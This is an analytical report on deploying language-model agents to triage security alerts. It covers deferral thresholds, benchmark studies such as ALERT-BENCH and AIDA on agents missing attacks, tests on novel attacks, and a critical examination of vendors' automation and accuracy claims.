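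Requiring approval for every containment is a sensible starting point for a SOC that is staffed around the clock and has no measurements of its own agent's mistakes, but it works less well as a permanent rule. UnderDefense itself notes that approvals have to stay rare to be meaningful, and an analyst who confirms the same laptop isolation every day may stop reading the evidence. Once the SOC has records of how often the agent's requests were right for a given type of machine, it can estimate *p* from its own cases and drop the approval requirement where a wrongful action would do little harm.

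## Getting novel attacks in front of a person

Requiring an analyst to approve containment actions, such as isolating a machine, does not help with attacks that the agent mistakes for harmless activity, because the agent closes those alerts and nobody reviews them. Novel attacks are especially likely to be missed, because they resemble nothing that was available to the people who built the detection rules, the agent and its tests.

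### Wrongful closures and wrongful escalations

If a missed attack costs an organisation $500,000 and an analyst's review of one alert costs $25, one missed attack costs as much as 20,000 unnecessary reviews.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily anyone notices them. An analyst who receives a harmless alert corrects the verdict, which gives the SOC a record of the mistake, but a wrongly closed alert leaves no such record. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for language models that pass some questions to human experts. The system learns whether an answer was right only when an expert reviews it. If it overestimates the model's accuracy on one kind of question early on, it stops sending that kind for review and never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

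An agent's stated confidence may not fall when it meets a novel attack, so a low score can't be relied on to bring the attack to a person. Checking the score against past alerts, as the containment rule requires, does not help, because a novel attack has no comparable past alerts. *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories learned from examples. Unless its designers let it decline, a classifier puts an unfamiliar case into one of the known categories, sometimes with high confidence. A language model was trained on descriptions of far more attacks than any one SOC has seen, but it can make a similar mistake. For example, after a hundred scheduled scans, it may mistake scanning by a compromised server for another scheduled scan.

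### ALERT-BENCH: how agents come to close real attacks

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH to study such closures (*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, 2026). They took four days of recorded logs from a network under a multi-stage attack and replayed them through Wazuh, a platform that collects logs and raises alerts. An agent received one alert at a time and had to decide what to search for before closing or escalating it. The sample contained 1,247 alerts, 225 from the attack and 1,022 from harmless activity.

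Five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning went through the whole sample, all on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

| Method | Procedure | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and gives a verdict | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
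| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | about 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 70.2% |

The simplest of the five methods did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed the most attacks. Self-Consistency sent the fewest alerts to analysts, 8.5%, but closed more than half of the attack alerts.

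The recorded investigations point to three causes. One is that the agents treated an empty search as proof that the alert was harmless. When none of ReAct's searches returned a record, it closed 98.6% of the attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search did. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. Attacks made up 18.4% of these closures and 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert closed after empty searches was about as likely to be an attack as one picked at random. A search can also come back empty because the agent searched the wrong hour or because nobody collects the relevant log.

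Self-review did more harm than good. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 changes, the agent had retrieved no new record and had only reinterpreted what it already had. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong, and the number of attacks it caught fell from 121 to 67.

The agents also investigated no harder before closing an alert than before escalating it, although no one may look at the alert again once it is closed. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Four of the five methods gathered fewer records before closing than before escalating.

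### AIDA: an independent challenge and a stricter test for closing

Tsegai and colleagues then designed AIDA, which divides the investigation among four components. A language model, the Strategist, decides what to search for. The Executor, an ordinary program, runs the searches and writes the results into a ledger that the other components can extend but not alter. It distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the ledger entries that support it.

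A second role, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it. The Judge can then escalate only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can close only with evidence of a harmless explanation or after an investigation complete enough to justify closing. If something important is missing, the Judge can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in total.

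One alert in the test concerned a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven logins from one address within three minutes and called them an attack, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that the ledger contained no failed login and no outside address, and that a mail program reconnecting would leave the same trace. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

Using the same model on the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, which would be roughly $1,100 a day for the 10,000 alerts in the running example.

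The Strategist's instructions are a likelier cause of the fall in missed attacks than the argument between the roles. Under those instructions, closing an alert is the higher-stakes decision, the agent should try other searches when the first ones find little, and an absence of related events does not make an alert harmless. The Judge overturned 31 of the Strategist's verdicts, all on harmless alerts that the Strategist wanted to escalate. In a smaller trial with 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full design. A SOC may therefore get much of the benefit by giving a simpler agent better instructions. The Judge did reduce false alarms, which rose from one to nine in the smaller trial when the Adversary made the final decision instead.

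#### How far the result carries over

AIDA wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. At that rate, it would send analysts about 117 harmless alerts a day in the running example, which is within the 200 they can handle. A 3.1% miss rate would mean one missed attack about every 32 days. But attacks made up 18% of the alerts in the test, compared with 0.01% in the example, and both rates may not hold in the new setting.

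The narrow range of attacks is a bigger limitation. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from scans for hidden directories on web servers or for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. AIDA missed three of those 220 and four of the remaining five. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the average is a poor guide to rarer attacks. The Strategist's instructions also cover how to treat alerts about scans, and the designers had tuned AIDA on 170 other alerts from the same recording. Not every SOC would want scans escalated one by one, either. In the Illinois measurements, scans that led nowhere counted as failed attempts and made up about a quarter of all alerts.

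AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a second recording, which had 337 alerts and more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It raised two false alarms. Tsegai and colleagues did not run the five simpler methods on this recording, so the comparison between methods covers only one scenario. For the attack alert that AIDA missed, the search returned only the original alert, and all three roles agreed on the wrong verdict.

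GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and results depend heavily on the model used. In the 300-alert trial, AIDA caught only 9% of the attacks when running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, but matched its GPT-4.1 results when running on Qwen3.5 9B, another small model. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports strong results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 135 alerts. But that test supplied the relevant network recording with each alert, so the agents did not have to find the evidence. It therefore cannot show whether newer models have stopped trusting searches that return nothing.

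#### What happens to an undetermined alert

A cautious design can still miss attacks because of how it classifies doubtful cases. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system that sends each alert through one or more of seven workflows, such as those for new user accounts or logins from places too far apart, and escalates the alert if any workflow finds grounds to. Compared with a single agent using the same tools, the system raised the F1 score for alerts that needed action from 0.66 to 0.78. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of escalations that were right. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, while the median time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

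If no workflow escalates an alert, CORTEX files it under one of several non-actionable categories, including "Undetermined", which covers insufficient evidence. An alert with too little evidence is therefore treated as non-actionable, just like one with a harmless explanation, and an attack that fits none of the seven workflows could easily end up as "Undetermined". Wei and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the data and incomplete context can affect the system. A SOC that buys a similar product should ask where undetermined alerts go and have them escalated.

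### Tests with attacks that the system has never seen

ALERT-BENCH does not specifically test whether a system detects novel attacks. The usual way to test this is to remove a whole family of attacks from the training data and measure how many of them the system detects. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, did this with six families of network attack and four classifiers, each set to flag about 1% of harmless traffic.

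| Classifier | Known families detected | Unseen families detected |
|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% |

Zaro also altered known attacks, for example by changing the timing and size of the traffic. The classifiers still caught between 90.9 and 99.7% of these under the strongest realistic changes. A vendor who tests an agent on disguised versions of old attacks has therefore not shown that it can handle new ones. Zaro also tried having the system reject any case it could not confidently assign to a known category, but this did not close the gap.

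A classifier can score well overall and still miss every new type of attack. In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), classifiers trained without two attack families detected none of the 159 traffic records from them. Their F1 score, weighted by the number of records in each category, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test traffic was harmless.

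Some results are better. *Semantic Multi-Agent Intrusion Detection for IoT* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system for connected devices detected 87.9% of unseen attacks on average. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) reports that detection varied substantially across 16 unseen ransomware families. This variation is a reason to distrust any single detection figure for novel attacks, since the next attack may resemble the easiest family to detect or the hardest.

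Most of this evidence concerns classifiers of network traffic, which can draw only on their training examples. An agent built on a language model may recognise an attack that is new to its SOC because the model's training data described a similar one. This also makes it hard to withhold an attack family from the agent in a test. No published study appears to have measured how language-model agents triage alerts from attacks first described after the model's training ended. Without such a study, a SOC has no good basis for assuming that its agent will miss unfamiliar attacks at the same rate as familiar ones.

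### When a review is worth its cost

Handing uncertain cases to a person is known as deferral. A simple rule for it compares the expected cost of closing an alert with the cost of reviewing it. Let *p* again be the probability of a real attack, *M* the cost of missing it and *R* the cost of a review. Closing the alert costs *pM* on average. Reviewing it costs *R*, provided that the reviewer recognises the attack. The agent should therefore escalate when

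*pM* > *R*, or *p* > *R* / *M*

Unlike the containment threshold, this rule weighs a missed attack against analysts' time. With *M* = $500,000 and *R* = $25, the threshold is 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The base rate in the running example is 1 in 10,000, so an alert the agent has learned nothing about has an expected loss of $50, twice the price of a review. Analysts applying the rule to the whole unsorted stream would therefore have to review every alert. That would cost $250,000 a day and, if $25 pays for 20 minutes, require more than 400 analysts working eight hours each.

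A good agent changes the answer because the alerts it closes have a lower *p*. If it misses 5% of attacks, the 9,800 closed alerts contain an average of 0.05 attacks a day, and each alert carries an expected loss of about $2.55. Closing them is then cheaper than reviewing them, and this holds up to a miss rate of 49%. Four of the five methods in ALERT-BENCH missed more than that, so on these figures a SOC using one of those four would do better to review every alert than to trust its closures.

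This calculation averages over all closed alerts. When an alert is unfamiliar, the agent's verdict carries little information, so *p* stays near the base rate and a review is still the better choice under the rule.

The threshold also depends on the reviewer's skill. If analysts recognise only a share *h* of the attacks put before them, a review prevents an expected loss of *phM*, and the threshold becomes *R* / (*hM*). With *h* at 50%, the threshold doubles to 0.01%, which equals the base rate, so reviewing an unsorted alert only breaks even.

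### Choosing 200 alerts out of 10,000

No SOC can review every alert the rule selects, so it should rank them by expected loss, *pM*, rather than by probability alone. An alert with a 0.1% chance of an attack on a server worth $2 million has an expected loss of $2,000. It should come before an alert with a 1% chance of an attack on a laptop, where a miss would cost $20,000 and the expected loss is $200. If analysts can review 200 alerts and the 200th has an expected loss of $400, every alert below $400 goes unread, even though a review costs only $25.

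Researchers call the automated version of this choice learning to defer. A program compares the model's answers with those of human experts on past cases and learns which cases to hand over. According to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026), most such methods learn once, from labelled data and recorded expert decisions. In a SOC, those records include the analysts' mistakes. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that learns to reproduce analysts' triage decisions. If analysts have always closed a certain kind of attack as harmless, a program trained this way will learn to close it too.

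The capacity limit has to reflect how much people can review in a day. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) sets a maximum for each expert in each period, such as a working day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on some days. For example, a SOC that can review 6,000 alerts a month cannot review 1,000 of them in one day.

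Saketos and colleagues go further and let the threshold depend on the queue. Each escalation delays the alerts behind it. If *W* stands for the cost of that extra delay, the rule becomes

*pM* > *R* + *W*

As the backlog grows, *W* rises and the agent escalates less. This uses analysts' time efficiently, but an attacker who sets off hundreds of noisy alerts may push a quieter one below the threshold.

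Their method uses a cautious estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level, to avoid overrating the model on little evidence. Over a million alerts, or 100 days in the running example, ten correct answers out of ten give an estimate of only 19%. A hundred out of a hundred give 85%, and a thousand out of a thousand give 98.4%. The system therefore sends many cases to experts at first and fewer as evidence accumulates.

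This level of caution would be hard to achieve in a SOC because attacks are so rare. To bring the assumed risk of a wrongful closure below 0.005%, analysts would have to review more than 300,000 alerts with the same confidence score and find every verdict correct. At 200 reviews a day, that would take over four years. The method also assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at a given confidence level never changes, but a new kind of attack would change that accuracy. Saketos and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and medical questions, not on security alerts.

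### Routing rules that do not use the agent's confidence

Because a learned ranking works best on attacks that resemble past ones, a SOC should reserve some of its review capacity for alerts chosen in other ways. An agent with AIDA's false-alarm rate would fill about 118 of the 200 daily review slots, including one for the real attack if the agent caught it. That leaves about 80 slots for alerts the agent would have closed.

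Some of these places can go to unfamiliar patterns. Tariq and colleagues put a separate program, the rejector, in front of the classifier. It learns only from known cases and scores each new case by its similarity to them. A case that scores below a threshold goes to a person before the classifier can force it into a known category. In a SOC, the rejector could look for combinations of program, account and destination that have never occurred on a given machine. The compromised database server in Illinois would have shown such a combination when it began logging in to outside machines.

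Unfamiliar activity is usually harmless, since every new piece of software produces some. The SOC therefore needs a daily limit on how much of it is sent for human review. Attacks can also look familiar, and the undetected traffic in the *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy* test included sessions that imitated ordinary web browsing. In Zaro's experiment, programs trained only on harmless traffic did not close the gap in detecting unseen attacks. A check for unfamiliar activity adds some protection, but a SOC cannot rely on it alone.

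Missing evidence is easier to check for. The system can keep an alert open until at least one search has returned records about the machine or user concerned. In ALERT-BENCH, about 18% of the investigations of harmless alerts closed the alert without finding any records. Escalating the same share in the running example would add some 1,800 escalations a day. Before escalating, an agent should therefore widen the time window, try other names for the machine and check that the log source is working. Only alerts that still lack evidence should go to a person, and a log source that has stopped sending data should trigger a separate alert.

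For critical assets, the rule can ignore *p*. A SOC might send a person every alert about the main login servers, the backups or the security tools, except those of the lowest severity. *M* is so large for these assets that even a tiny probability justifies a review. The list of assets has to be short, because each busy server on it uses up review places every day.

Disagreement between agents is another useful signal, but it also produces many false alarms. The best single method in ALERT-BENCH caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts, while at least one of the five methods escalated 199 of them. Escalating an alert whenever any method did would have cut the miss rate from 40% to 12%. It would also have escalated 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 14%, which is about 1,400 a day in the running example. A SOC could instead use disagreement to trigger further investigation, and escalate only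 if the result is still unclear. Agreement proves little, since all five methods missed the same 26 attacks, and they shared one model and one set of search tools.

None of these rules will catch a novel attack that looks ordinary, is well covered by logs and affects an unimportant machine. Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts gives a small chance of finding it.

### Do people handle unfamiliar attacks better?

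Escalating a novel attack makes sense only if the person who receives it is likely to handle it better than the agent. Many systems are designed on this assumption. Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer*, assume that predictive AI struggles with novel situations that require context and judgement. Tariq and colleagues write that people, unlike AI systems, know what they do not know. These claims are reasons to build a system that defers to people, but they do not measure how analysts perform.

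Evidence from a working SOC is less favourable to analysts. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) observed five junior analysts during 400 investigations. The researchers had replayed ten attacks into the SOC's sensors and mixed the resulting alerts with real, harmless ones. The analysts looked at the behaviour of the machine concerned in 97% of investigations, but checked evidence about the attack itself in only 58%, the detection rule and its relevance in 53%, and related alerts in 48%. They often relied on their memory of similar alerts, and only once looked up how often the same alert had occurred before.

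These habits resemble the agents' failures. Although quick explanations from past experience work well for routine alerts, they work badly for an attack that looks routine. The analysts did put more work into the real attacks, taking a median of eight steps compared with four for the other alerts. They looked for evidence of the attack in 89% of those investigations, but checked related alerts only half the time. All five had about three months' experience, so senior analysts might do better.

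Structured investigation helps people as well as agents. Kersten and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which analysts checked the rule's relevance, then related alerts, then the machine's behaviour and finally the evidence of an attack. Following this order raised the odds of a correct classification by 167%, which would take an analyst who is otherwise right half the time to about 73%. A tool built around the same order helped a second group of four analysts gather all the relevant information about real attacks in fewer steps.

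People's one clear advantage is access to information outside the logs. Three of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH were identical to harmless ones except for the time and a process number, and AIDA missed all three. An analyst reading the same lines would have had no better chance of catching them, but could phone the server's owner and ask whether anyone was running a test.

A simulation by Tariq and colleagues suggests how much this extra work matters. On an old collection of network intrusions that included unfamiliar types, a classifier alone was right in 33.4% of cases. Deferring selected cases to a simulated expert raised accuracy only to 35.2%, but letting the expert investigate further with an AI collaborator raised it to 96.2%. The experts were programs whose knowledge the researchers had set in advance, so the exact figures are weak evidence about real analysts. The results still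 show that deferral achieves little when the expert knows no more than the classifier and cannot find out more.

No published study appears to have given the same unfamiliar attacks to both analysts and language-model agents, so the claim that people handle novelty better is plausible but unproven. The stronger reason to escalate is that a person can seek information the agent cannot reach. An unfamiliar alert should therefore come with the original log lines, a list of the searches that found nothing, and the name of someone who knows the system. Seeking more information takes longer than confirming a routine verdict, so the analyst should have enough time to call that person.

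## Checking claims about how much has been automated

An agent gives analysts time for unfamiliar alerts only if it can safely close most of the others. The main evidence that it can do so is often a single percentage in a vendor's announcement. Even if correct, that percentage may be of little use to a buyer, because vendors use similar words for very different measurements.

### What "99% automated" can mean

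Suppose a vendor tells the SOC in the running example that its agent automates 99% of triage. The value of that claim depends on which alerts the vendor counted. If the agent handles only phishing reports, which make up 1,500 of the 10,000 daily alerts, 99% of them is 1,485 alerts, or about 15% of the total.

The meaning of an automation claim also depends on how much of the work on each alert the agent does. It may look up the machine and the user before an analyst opens the alert, recommend a verdict, close the alert or contain the suspected attack. A vendor could call any of these automated, even if an analyst still handles every alert.

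If the vendor also claims that the verdicts were correct, someone must have supplied the correct answers. That could be the vendor's analysts, the customer's analysts, or researchers who staged an attack and know which alerts it caused. Someone also chose which customers and weeks to count, and a vendor reporting its own results can leave out a pilot that went badly.

Five measurements are easily confused in such claims. The table compares two agents over 100 days of the running example, with a million alerts and 100 attacks. One agent closes every alert, while the other escalates 200 a day and wrongly closes five of the attacks. The table assumes that analysts reading every alert would recognise 80 of the attacks and make no other mistakes, and that each closed alert saves five minutes.

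| Measurement | Agent that closes everything | Agent that escalates 200 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | 100% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 98.0% |
| Agreement with analysts | 99.99% | about 98% |
| Time saved per day | 833 hours | 817 hours |
| Attacks passed to a person | 0 of 100 | 95 of 100 |

The useless agent does better on every row except the last. It agrees with the analysts slightly more often than it is right, because it repeats their 20 mistakes. The hours saved are doubtful for both agents, because saving 833 hours a day would require a team of more than 100 people who had been reading every alert.

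### Sparing analysts more alerts and missing more attacks

The ALERT-BENCH results of Tsegai and colleagues show the same reversal. Self-Consistency, the majority-vote method, spared analysts the most alerts, and AIDA spared them the fewest. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Self-Consistency | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts spared | 91.5% | 81.6% |
| Alerts sent to analysts, out of 1,247 | 106 | 230 |
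| Harmless alerts among those sent | 3 | 12 |
| Attack alerts closed, out of 225 | 122 (54.2%) | 7 (3.1%) |
| Share of closed alerts that were harmless | 89.3% | 99.3% |

AIDA sent analysts 124 more alerts than the other system did, and 115 of those came from the attack. A buyer choosing by automation rate would have picked the other system, which closed more than half of the attack alerts.

Harmless alerts made up 82% of the sample in this test, so an automation rate above 82% is enough by itself to show that a system closed some attack alerts. In the running example, harmless alerts make up 99.99% of the total, so a rate of 98% or 99% does not show whether the system closed any attack alerts.

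The share of closed alerts that were harmless also depends on the base rate. In the running example, if an agent missed half of all attacks, about 99.995% of the alerts it closed would still be harmless. *InsightIDR AI Alert Triage Automatically Classifies Alerts with 99.93% Benign Alert Accuracy* (2025), from the security company Rapid7, gives its figure as both "benign alert accuracy" and a "benign alert closure rate". The first could mean the share of closed alerts that were harmless, in which case an agent that closed every alert in the running example would score higher than 99.93%. The second could mean the share of harmless alerts that the agent closed, which leaves out attacks, and neither reading gives a false-negative rate.

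Rapid7 applies its figure to more than 8 trillion alerts a week, which would leave more than 5.6 billion (0.07%). No team could read that many, so "alert" here probably means something closer to a raw log event.

### What the vendors measured

#### Shares of work

Microsoft's 75% is a share of phishing and malware investigations, not of all alerts. It comes from internal tests in which the company's own defenders supervised the agents. Microsoft gives no error rate and does not define "automate", so the agents may have closed those investigations alone or completed them for an expert to check. The 99.99% "confidence rating" in the same article applies to Microsoft's fixed controls, not to the language-model agents.

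Sophos is more explicit about the end point. According to the company announcement in TechIntelPro's *Sophos Agentic SOC Compresses Threat Response to 89 Seconds* (2026), AI closed 52% of the cases in its managed security service over a year without human intervention. A case can contain several alerts, so this percentage can't be compared with a share of alerts. The 89 seconds in the title is the time from the creation of a case to a fully automated response. It covers only cases that the AI has authority to resolve, so it excludes those that waited for an analyst.

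UnderDefense (2026) describes its approach as "AI collects context, and you decide", but it also reports automatically closing at least 95% of investigations as false positives. Closing an investigation is a decision, so people decide at most 5% of cases.

#### Agreement with analysts

CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its agent, Charlotte AI, triages detections with "over 98% accuracy". A footnote defines accuracy as matching the decisions of the company's own managed-response analysts. A CrowdStrike blog post from the same day uses the better term "agreement rate". According to the post, the agent handles alerts from endpoints, such as laptops and servers, and learned from millions of triage decisions. Its training drew on the work of the same analyst team, so high agreement is expected. Agreement is valuable if the team is good, but this measure counts any mistakes the agent learned from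 the team as successes.

CrowdStrike does not report how much of the other 2% was real attacks the agent closed and how much was harmless alerts it escalated. In the running example, 2% is 200 alerts a day, so an agent could reach 98% agreement and still close every alert about a real attack.

Figures like these lose their definitions as people repeat them. CrowdStrike announced agreement of over 98% and savings of more than 40 hours a week. Tom's Hardware Italia reports the same two numbers as the result of several unnamed deployments, which a reader could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

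The trial results from Stellar Cyber raise a different problem, because the published figures conflict. The company, which calls the study independent, reports that its agent analysed 138,475 alerts, closed 64% as false positives, escalated 15% and routed the rest as "informational". *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI Achieves 99.7% Accuracy in Security Alerts*, a summary by the news aggregator ThreatCluster, gives 8,047 closures and 1,875 escalations over 124 days, and explains the 99.7% as agreement with human analysts.

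These counts don't fit together, since 64% of 138,475 is about 88,600. They would fit if the agent made about 12,600 decisions, or one for every 11 alerts. The system may have grouped alerts before deciding, or decided on only some of them. The 64% would then be a share of decisions, not alerts. Stellar Cyber's heading, "15% of True Positives escalated", is also confusing. Read literally, it would mean that the agent failed to escalate 85% of the real threats. The company doesn't say how many attacks the agent closed.

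#### Time saved

CrowdStrike calculated its figure of 40 hours saved a week by multiplying the average number of alerts the agent triaged by the five minutes its analysts estimate each one takes, which implies about 480 alerts a week. The calculation does not subtract the time customers spend checking the agent's work, and it assumes that they would otherwise have triaged every alert.

Swimlane's *Inside Our AI SOC* describes the automation company's own SOC. Within 30 days of introducing agents, the average time to resolve a case fell by 51%, from 18 minutes to 8.75. The agents close about 350 cases a week and save about 60 hours, or roughly ten minutes a case, which is plausible for simple work. But Swimlane does not give the total number of cases or the number that the agents closed wrongly. The article ends by advertising a demonstration of how the product can handle "99% of your tier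 1 SOC tasks", but offers no measurement to support that figure. Swimlane's *New Hero AI expert agents close the security talent gap* (2026) reports a 75% fall in response time in the company's own SOC, without dates that would explain the difference from 51%.

An average response time is a weak measure of an agent because quick closures dominate it. Suppose the agent in the running example closes 9,800 alerts in one minute each and escalates another 200, which take an hour each. The average is 2.2 minutes. If the escalated alerts then take two hours each, the average rises only to 3.4 minutes, although every real attack the agent caught now takes twice as long to handle.

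Stellar Cyber reports that its agent saves analysts 19 minutes of every hour, or about 32%. In an earlier announcement, the company claimed that unnamed early adopters had cut triage time by 60 to 80%. Both figures could be true if triage takes up about half of an analyst's day. A manager who applied the 60 to 80% figure to all of the team's hours would greatly overestimate the saving.

### Controlled trials

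A controlled trial compares analysts who have the tool with similar analysts who don't. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group had better analysts to begin with.

#### Microsoft's trial on phishing reports

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested Microsoft's own agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company. The analysts reviewed emails drawn from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts judged malicious. One group of 52 analysts received emails in random order with no AI. A second group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the suspicious emails first. The remaining 59 received emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that an agent had produced the order.

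The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so Bono planted some by swapping verdicts and explanations. Each analyst's queue of 25 included one malicious email labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled malicious.

In normal use, the product closes every email it judges harmless, and analysts see only the rest. In the trial, analysts reviewed all 25 emails, so Bono used the trial data to calculate the results for normal use. If the agent made no mistakes and about 12% of emails were malicious, analysts using it would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. If 20% of emails were malicious, and the agent caught 80% of them and was right about 80% of the emails it flagged, analysts would find 3.1 times as many. Bono attributes about 83% of the gain in both cases to the shorter queue, which is worthwhile only if the agent is right about the emails it closes.

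The effect on missed attacks is less clear than Bono suggests. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, together they catch 70%. The control group caught 79%. After adjustment for experience, the difference was four percentage points and not statistically significant. Bono concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection, but a trial with 11 malicious emails cannot rule out a modest loss, and he had set out to test whether the catch rate would stay within about three points.

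Analysts who saw the agent's wrong "not malicious" verdicts missed 46% of those emails, while the control group, which saw no verdicts, missed 17% of such emails. For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the two groups did not differ clearly. Bono infers that showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared is of little use, since they mostly agree with it. The result equally supports showing them some of those emails without the verdict.

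This is the best published evidence on how an agent affects triage, and it is favourable. But it is a vendor's study of its own product, and it covers only phishing reports, where malicious cases were about a thousand times more common than in the running example.

#### The Dropzone trial

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, ran a trial with Dropzone AI, which sells a triage agent. It randomly assigned 148 participants to work on two simulated alerts with or without the agent. One alert was about unauthorised access to cloud storage and the other about failed logins. Participants with the agent finished 45% faster on the first alert and 61% faster on the second.

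The alliance also reports 22% and 29% greater accuracy. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracy scores of 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second, which are relative gains of only 13% and 5%. The two sets of figures probably measure different things. *Beyond the Hype*, Dropzone AI's page promoting the study, gives the 22 to 29% as the gain in "identifying required actions", which is a different task from reaching the right verdict.

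Investigations became 29% less complete from the first alert to the second among people working by hand, and 16% less complete among those using the agent. This suggests that the agent helps people stay thorough, although two alerts are a short test of fatigue.

Dropzone supported the project as a corporate member, and the alliance states that members have no influence on its research. The company advertises the results as independent, with "No vendor spin". A more important limitation is that both alerts had already reached a person as suspected attacks. The trial therefore supports using an agent to help with investigations, but provides no evidence about letting one close alerts by itself.

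The *AI cybersecurity study* from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reports that 45 SOC analysts at the security company eSentire asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine tasks such as interpreting technical data. These observations are evidence of what analysts find useful, but not of how many attacks they catch.

### Is an imperfect agent better than unread alerts?

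An agent that misses attacks may still be better than a team that never opens most of its alerts. Prophet Security, another vendor, argues in an article for The Hacker News that teams with limited staff can investigate only a sample of their alerts, while an agent can investigate all of them, including the low-severity ones that sometimes turn out to be real attacks.

Estimates of how many alerts go unread are high but poorly sourced. Rapid7 cites a survey in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them, but elsewhere the same article gives 67% as the share that analysts are "unable to deal with". *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) cites an estimate that as many as 67% of security incidents go unresolved. Tom's Hardware Italia reports that fully staffed teams handle only 22% of 10,000 daily alerts.

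A simple comparison tests the argument. Let *s* be the share of attacks that appear among the alerts the team reads now, and *m* the agent's false-negative rate. If analysts are equally good at recognising attacks in either case, the agent puts more attacks in front of them when

1 − *m* > *s*, or *m* < 1 − *s*

Suppose the team in the running example reads 2,200 alerts a day. Teams read the most severe alerts first, so those 2,200 might contain 70% of the attacks. The agent would then have to miss fewer than 30% of attacks to improve on the team. All five of the simpler methods in ALERT-BENCH missed more than that, while AIDA missed far fewer. If the team instead picked alerts at random, *s* would be 22%, and even Self-Consistency, which missed 54% of attacks, would more than double the number that reach an analyst.

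The argument also holds only if there are too many alerts for people to read. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) describes a language model that filtered alerts before analysts saw them. The model cut false positives from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack. Of the 39 attacks that the detection system had found, 12 to 17 disappeared from the queue entirely. At 20 minutes each, 33 false positives a day take 11 hours to review, so two analysts could have read every alert without the filter, and all 39 attacks would have stayed in the queue.

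Many organisations may be closer to that case than to the running example. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), which reports on a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners for Prophet Security, found that the median organisation received roughly 100 alerts a day, while a few very large ones raised the average to close to 1,000.

Prophet's argument is most convincing when the agent works only on alerts the team would not have read. Every attack it finds there is a gain, and the drawback is the time analysts spend on its false alarms. Once the agent closes alerts that people used to read, the SOC needs to know its false-negative rate. Prophet claims accuracy above 98%, including for real attacks. That would be more than good enough, but the article doesn't describe any test that supports the figure.

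### Deployment and staffing

Surveys find that many SOCs use AI but far fewer rely on it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on 444 responses to a survey by the security training organisation SANS Institute, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. A separate SANS survey on AI in security found that 27% of practitioners describe their deployment as mature production. CXO Insight ME reports that in the previous year's SOC survey, 42% used such tools without customisation.

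Kohgadai reports lower adoption, with 40% running AI in their SOC and another 56% evaluating or piloting it. The SANS figure of 79% may be higher partly because its question includes machine learning, which security products used long before language models.

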